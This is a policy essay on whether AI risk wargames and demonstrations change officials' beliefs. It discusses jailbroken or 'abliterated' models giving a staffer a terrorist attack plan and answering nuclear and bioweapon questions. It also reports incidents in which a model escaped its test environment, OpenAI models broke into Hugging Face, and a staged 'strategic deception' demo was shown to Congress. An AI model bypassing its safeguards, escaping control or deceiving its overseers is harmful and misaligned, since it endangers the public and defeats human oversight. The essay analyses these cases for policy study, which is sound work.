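*Intelligence Rising* is probably the longest-running of these games. Teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years as AI becomes steadily more powerful, and players have included officials, technology company staff and students. In a 2024 study of AI races, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games and asked how the facilitators' own views had evolved. They found that races between teams were destabilising, that avoiding disaster depended heavily on international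 cooperation, and that players reached agreements but struggled to make them hold. Facilitators noticed these patterns in games they ran themselves, and they also decided how fast AI advanced. They thought the game had effectively exposed players to the difficulties of governing AI, but the researchers did not compare players' beliefs before and after.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a tabletop game in which people play roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. If the AI betrays its makers, it does so because the person playing it thought it would, so the betrayal is almost no evidence about real AI. The other players' responses are better evidence of how people would react, since those players are at least playing humans.

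About 25 of these games helped shape *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in April 2025. The following month JD Vance, the vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. If the games influenced Vance, they did so through a piece of writing, much as a novel about a biological attack had influenced Bill Clinton. His alarm at Mythos a year later is also slightly harder to attribute to Mythos alone, because he had already read the argument that AI might escape control.

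RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise adapts its old "Day After" format, in which players act as the president's most senior national security advisers. They must respond to deadly cyberattacks without knowing at first whether a hostile state, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI system is responsible. RAND's account focuses on the government's readiness, especially how much the players' choices depended on working out who or what was behind the attacks. This is a practical lesson, like those officials drew from Ivy League 82, and does not show whether the players came to think such an attack more likely.

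The Hoover Institution's game about AI weapons in a crisis between the United States and China has had the most players, about 300 over two or three years. Its early results are reassuring about people. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that players generally did not trust the AI and hedged when they adopted it. They wanted some human oversight even if it made the weapon less effective, but hardly anyone wanted humans to act without help from a machine. When her team had language models play, the models also mostly chose human control. The models' choices add little evidence, because models learn from human writing, in which people say they want to stay in control.

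These results favour the optimist's belief that people will be careful over the pessimist's belief that they won't. But players lose nothing by being careful. Outside the game, many people have given AI agents such as OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, broad permission to act for them because it is convenient. Players of *Intelligence Rising*, who face competitive pressure, seem to have behaved less cautiously, so the pressure in a scenario may affect players' behaviour more than their opinions of AI do.

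Schneider's team is studying whether people who work in technology or the military play differently from students. In her experience, expertise matters less the more a game is about broad strategy, and undergraduates play many such games much as practitioners do. If that is true here, the results may be some evidence of how officials would behave in a crisis, even though few of the players were senior officials, but they don't show how playing would change an official's beliefs.

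No before-and-after results are known for any of the four games. Hoover's would be the easiest to study, because the team runs the same game repeatedly with different people. A short questionnaire at the start and end of each session would show whether players changed their estimate of how likely such a weapon is to fail. A sharp rise in that estimate would be a bad sign, because the failure is scripted.

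## Does the lesson carry over to AI demonstrations?

People who stage AI risk demonstrations for officials often rely on an argument from history, usually without spelling it out. It has five premises:

1. Some simulation exercises changed what powerful people believed.
2. Identifiable features of those exercises did the persuading.
3. AI risk demonstrations have the same features.
4. When leaders' beliefs change, policy changes.
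5. The new beliefs would be closer to the truth than the old ones.

If all five premises are true, showing officials what AI can do is a good way to get better AI policy. But if each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

### How much the history can prove

John Hamre's case is decent evidence that exercises can persuade, even though he is the only clear example of a changed belief and he also changed jobs that summer. The argument depends only on persuasion being possible. But his case can't provide a success rate, which an organiser would want to know when deciding whether to spend a year on a demonstration.

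The claim about features is weaker, since it rests on a dozen famous cases judged in hindsight. Two of the features have support that doesn't depend on those cases. It follows from Bayes' rule that an official can't learn anything from a result that would have been the same whatever the truth. And she can act fastest on things she controls, which is almost what having authority means.

There is less evidence that taking part in person changes people's views, and some of it suggests the opposite. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which people worked under an algorithmic boss. Whether good or bad, the experience affected their job satisfaction and performance but not their views on the government's use of AI. Expert commentary did shift those views, even when it contradicted what people already thought. The workers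 weren't officials, and being managed by software is not much like watching it plan an attack. Still, the result gives organisers reason to question the assumption that first-hand experience is more persuasive than a good briefing.

### Matching the demonstrations to the features

The table compares the three kinds of AI risk demonstration with the features of the persuasive exercises.

| Feature | Capability demonstration | Staged-behaviour test | Role-played AI crisis |
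|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers take part | Sometimes, at the keyboard | No | Yes, but seldom senior ones |
| Result not fixed in advance | Yes, if the audience picks the task | Partly: researchers design the scene | For the human players only |
| Real system | Yes for hacking, no for weapons recipes | Real model, fictional setting | No |
| Messenger has no stake | Rarely | Rarely | Partly |
| Remedy ready and affordable | For software flaws | Partly | No |
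| Leaves prior commitments alone | If the remedy is patching | Not for opponents of regulation | Depends on the player |
| Similar real event soon after | Yes, in 2026 | Partly, in 2026 | No |

Hacking demonstrations are most like Eligible Receiver because they expose real flaws that the software's owners can check. Demonstrations about weapons prove less, though they may feel much the same to an audience.

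On 1 September 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, set up laptops in a House hearing room. The laptops ran "abliterated" models, which have been modified to stop refusing requests. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional staffer asked one model how to carry out a terrorist attack and got a step-by-step plan. The staffer then typed "Should I do this?" and the model answered, "Yes, you should."

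The visitors learned something true and important. More than 5,000 such models exist, anyone can download them for free, and Representative Don Bacon, for one, had not heard of them. Because the staffer chose the question, nobody could have prepared the answer. But an unworkable plan would have looked much the same on the screen. The model's "yes" is also weak evidence of malice, since a very compliant model might endorse almost any plan. The staffer could have tested this by asking the model whether to call the police instead.

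The same centre had held a closed session for House members in April. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). But a chatbot can't supply enriched uranium, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm than their existing tools do.

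Researchers have done this for biology. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have. But when 153 people did the laboratory work itself, the researchers found no significant effect from AI on whether they completed its several stages. This shows that people with alarming instructions can still be far from producing a virus. The trial used models from mid-2025 and could have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't show that today's models are harmless.

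A demonstration can still be strong evidence for a narrower claim. CivAI, a non-profit, built an app that got well-known models to produce what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax, and showed it privately in Washington about two dozen times. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that one group of senior congressional staff were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this.

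TIME's reporter could not tell whether the recipes would work, though CivAI said outside experts had found them largely correct. CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". That is a fair description of the evidence that guardrails can fail, but not of the evidence that a novice could start a pandemic.

Staged-behaviour tests are less like the persuasive exercises, because researchers choose the scene and often want a particular reaction to it. According to MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*, students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed congressional staff a demonstration of "strategic deception" by AI in February 2025. The advocacy group that ran the exhibition was confident it would help pass legislation, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*. A sceptical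 staffer could reasonably discount the demonstration because of that aim.

Role-played crises match worst of all, because people decide what the AI does, though they can still show how a government might cope.

### Four ways in which AI differs

The company that demonstrates an AI model's dangers usually also sells the model. The National Security Agency wanted money and influence when it broke into the Pentagon's networks, but it was not selling what it demonstrated. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the company had annualised revenue of $30 billion and offers from investors that valued it at $800 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. Kahn and Forlini (2026) note in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that many people hear claims that a model is dangerous as marketing, because such claims also make the model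 sound powerful and useful.

Independent testing is the best answer to this suspicion. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos and judged it substantially better at hacking than any model it had assessed before. Companies' admissions of failure also deserve more trust than their claims about how powerful their models are, because admitting failure can drive customers away. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one security researcher asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

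AI systems also change within months, whereas the Pentagon's networks changed slowly enough for the lessons of 1997 to stay useful for years. The AI Security Institute has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If the doubling time is four months, a year-old demonstration shows tasks only an eighth as long as those current models can complete. A company can also reply that it has fixed the problem. For example, CivAI's app used older models, and newer ones resisted such tricks better.

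*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a test can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A success therefore remains proof of a capability, but a failure may be overturned by a later test. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them after several. An official who was reassured by the 5% result would have been badly wrong.

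Slowing AI down would require far more of companies and governments than patching networks does. Hamre's first remedy needed a couple of dozen people. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to help selected organisations find and fix flaws, and nobody had to give up a product. In a real slowdown, companies would have to forgo revenue and governments would have to trust their rivals.

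*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race to build AI as capable as people. In this model, a frightening event hardly slows the race unless it changes what the players stand to gain or lose by racing, and it can even speed the race up. Suppose a government is sure that either it or its rival will build such a system, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it builds the system first and 10% if its rival does. Going first then lowers the risk by five percentage points. If a demonstration persuades the government that the catastrophe would be twice as bad, those five points matter twice as much, so it has more reason to hurry. This stops being true if both sides can agree to wait, but a demonstration does little to bring about such an agreement.

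The last difference is that the worst outcome, human extinction caused by AI, has no precedent. Nobody can demonstrate it, so officials have to infer it from smaller things, such as a break-in or a blackmail note. Nobody could demonstrate a nuclear war either, but people had seen Hiroshima and knew roughly what more and bigger bombs would do.

Suppose an official thinks a catastrophe would require four things: AI would have to become capable enough, turn against people, escape its developer's controls and defeat everyone else's attempts to stop it. If she gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.25%. A demonstration that makes her certain of one of them doubles that to 12.5%. A colleague who also gave that one 50%, but gives the other three 10% each, would go from 0.05% to 0.1%. His estimate has doubled too, but he will probably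 say that the demonstration changed nothing. This is one reason optimists can watch a model misbehave and remain unworried, as Steven Byrnes predicted.

The historical comparison is therefore strongest for hacking demonstrations that require patches, testing and restricted access in response. It is much weaker for demonstrations meant to persuade a doubtful official that AI could end in catastrophe and that companies should slow down.

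### Do officials need a disaster?

An official who is convinced by a demonstration may still do nothing about it. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Senator John Kennedy proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought this was about all the Senate could manage and that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. The Senate blocked even Kennedy's bill, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

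The executive branch moved much faster that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everybody, including its own staff, and the controls lasted about two weeks. Officials could turn their worries into policy within days because they already had a legal power to use. That power was a poor fit, however. In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu complained that Washington had improvised with a trade rule not designed for AI, and wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

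Many people who worry about AI doubt that any demonstration will move a legislature. They expect policy to change after a "warning shot", a real event serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not so serious that it is too late to respond. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares this to a blood test its author took. The author had known for months that an unhealthy diet was a risk, but changed it only after seeing the results. Kahn and Forlini likewise mention security experts who thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act.

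Elmore (2025) replies in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that an event becomes a warning only for people who already understand what it means. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided they would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators discover the real cause, most people have stopped following the story or settled on another explanation.

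The months before the Hugging Face break-in give this view some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier incidents that got little attention. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, deep in a 244-page document, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The essay suggests that the July break-in may have attracted more notice partly because the companies stressed its importance. That is plausible, but the break-in was also more serious in one respect, because OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown flaw.

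*When have warning shots led to international…* compares several older disasters, which also suggest that preparation matters. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to reforms in the United States but to no treaty. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. Fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had people who could draft the text. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations. By the time governments signed a treaty two years later, DuPont had profitable substitutes for the chemicals responsible. These are a few famous cases chosen by people who knew how they ended, so they call for the same caution as the list of wargames.

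*Warning shots a theory* argues that leaders won't need a disaster to make them act on AI. It says politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but AI threatens them personally, and they will act once they realise it. Its best example is nuclear weapons, which governments took very seriously before anybody had set one off, but they responded by racing to build them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, then spent decades building more bombs. Leaders who feared for their lives might well respond to AI by wanting to have it first.

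Even a disaster might not persuade committed sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics expected that an escalating series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

On balance, the evidence favours those who stress preparation. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so lawmakers did not lack ideas. But the bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model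 that OpenAI had not released. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee.

However, a warning helps whoever has a plan ready, even if that plan has little to do with the danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks of 11 September provided an excuse.

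Demonstrations may therefore help most before a real event, by teaching officials what it would mean. Mythos seems to have helped officials understand the break-ins that followed in this way.

### Informing and manipulating

Even if AI demonstrations persuade officials and change policy, the policy will improve only if the officials' beliefs have become more accurate. Dark Winter showed that an exercise can persuade people while misleading them.

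One way to tell whether a demonstration informed or manipulated an official is to ask whether she would keep her new belief if she knew exactly how the organisers had made the demonstration. If she would drop it on learning that they tried 200 versions, or that a search engine gives the same answer, the demonstration manipulated her, even if every word on the screen was real.

Organisers can mislead without hiding anything so specific. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends choosing which AI risks to stress by how well they mobilise the public. Each risk may be real, but somebody who hears only about the most moving ones will get a distorted idea of which are largest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as "convincing warning shots". This could be good research if the researchers would publish a reassuring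 result just as readily, but officials would learn very little if the researchers kept changing the scenario until it frightened people.

Fiction can also move forecasts, even though an invented event is not evidence about the world. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study of 42 people, found that a story about a national conflict driven by AI raised the estimated chance of a robust pause in AI development by the United States and China from 13% to 19%. The story may have reminded readers of a real consideration, that a frightening crisis could push rivals to cooperate, or it may simply have made cooperation easier to imagine. A study this small can't separate these explanations, and an organiser who sees such a shift in an audience can't assume that the audience's forecasts have improved.

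Some critics think Mythos pushed officials too far, including a Washington Examiner columnist who called the administration's move away from its light-touch approach "a textbook overcorrection". Outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model, which is evidence that officials did not overestimate it. The drawbacks of the new rules might still outweigh their benefits, but a demonstration of hacking could not have settled that question.

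### Advertising the danger, and wearing it out

Officials who are shown a dangerous AI capability also learn that they could have it. The Next Web reported that within two weeks of the Mythos announcement, the Treasury wanted to use the model to look for weaknesses in the department's own systems, and parts of the intelligence agencies were already testing it, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company that made it.

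Much of this interest was healthy, since it's good to use such a model to find your own flaws before an enemy does. But an official who leaves a demonstration thinking "we need this" may become less willing to restrict it, and a foreign government may draw the same conclusion. Criminals can learn from a demonstration too. CivAI sensibly keeps its biological app secret for this reason, but the secrecy also prevents most outsiders from checking the app's output.

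Officials may also lose interest after repeated alarms. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their supplement that when AI systems try a little harder to escape tomorrow, "it won't be news", and that by the time they succeed it will be too late. Losing interest is sometimes reasonable, because a tenth demonstration that shows the same thing as the first nine adds hardly any evidence. A staffer who has attended ten demonstrations without seeing any harm in the outside world may also start to think the danger is exaggerated.

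So far, 2026 fits this prediction badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that with Mythos there were now enough "data points" to make the trend clear. The two events added to each other because they were different, in that nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face. Organisers who don't want to wear out an audience should probably wait until they have something new to show.

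### Designing a better demonstration

A committee that wanted to learn from a demonstration, and not just be frightened by one, could ask for five things.

A demonstration could start with an independent host, because people are more likely to believe a host with no stake in the result. NCITE is fairly close to independent. It has no model to sell, but it depends on the Department of Homeland Security for money, and a centre that studies terrorist threats has some interest in finding them. A government testing institute would also be suitable if it published the demonstrations that failed. The companies have made independent testing easier in principle. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees.

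Before the demonstration, the host should ask everyone to write down what they expect to happen, what result would change their minds and what they would then do. This follows from the need for a result that could have gone the other way, and it guards against hindsight bias. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how AI companies already do something similar by promising to add protections if a model passes certain tests. People who think dangerous AI is far away can easily accept such a promise, because if they are right, the company never has to add the protections.

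Officials should then type the questions themselves. Pedro Allende, the Department of Homeland Security's under secretary for science and technology, considers this "irreplaceable" for members of Congress. Part of the argument for it is the value of participation, for which the evidence is mixed. A better reason is that an official who picks her own question knows that nobody staged the answer. She should also have a second computer with an ordinary search engine and no AI. If both computers give her the same recipe, the model has added less danger than she thought. For a biological question, she would also need an expert to explain which steps would fail and why.

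The host should disclose the set-up and the failure rate, including the model's name and age, how many prompts the researchers tried, how often the model refused and what help it had. At the April session the organisers concealed the models' names, so members could not tell whether the models were current or obsolete. Disclosure lets officials examine the evidence for themselves, as Hamre could. The host should withhold details that would help an attacker, but can include the refusal rate because it would not help anyone build a weapon.

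Finally, a remedy should be available, since officials have almost always acted promptly when they had something practical to order. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of AI models, which work as tripwires and not as forecasts. A government has to decide who will respond, and with what authority, before a tripwire is triggered.

This last item conflicts with the first, because a host who arrives with a favourite bill is no longer independent. The committee could solve this by splitting the work. The host would demonstrate the danger in the morning, and in the afternoon the committee's own staff would present several possible responses, estimating what each would cost and how much of the risk it would remove. One option should be to do nothing for six months and then repeat the same test.
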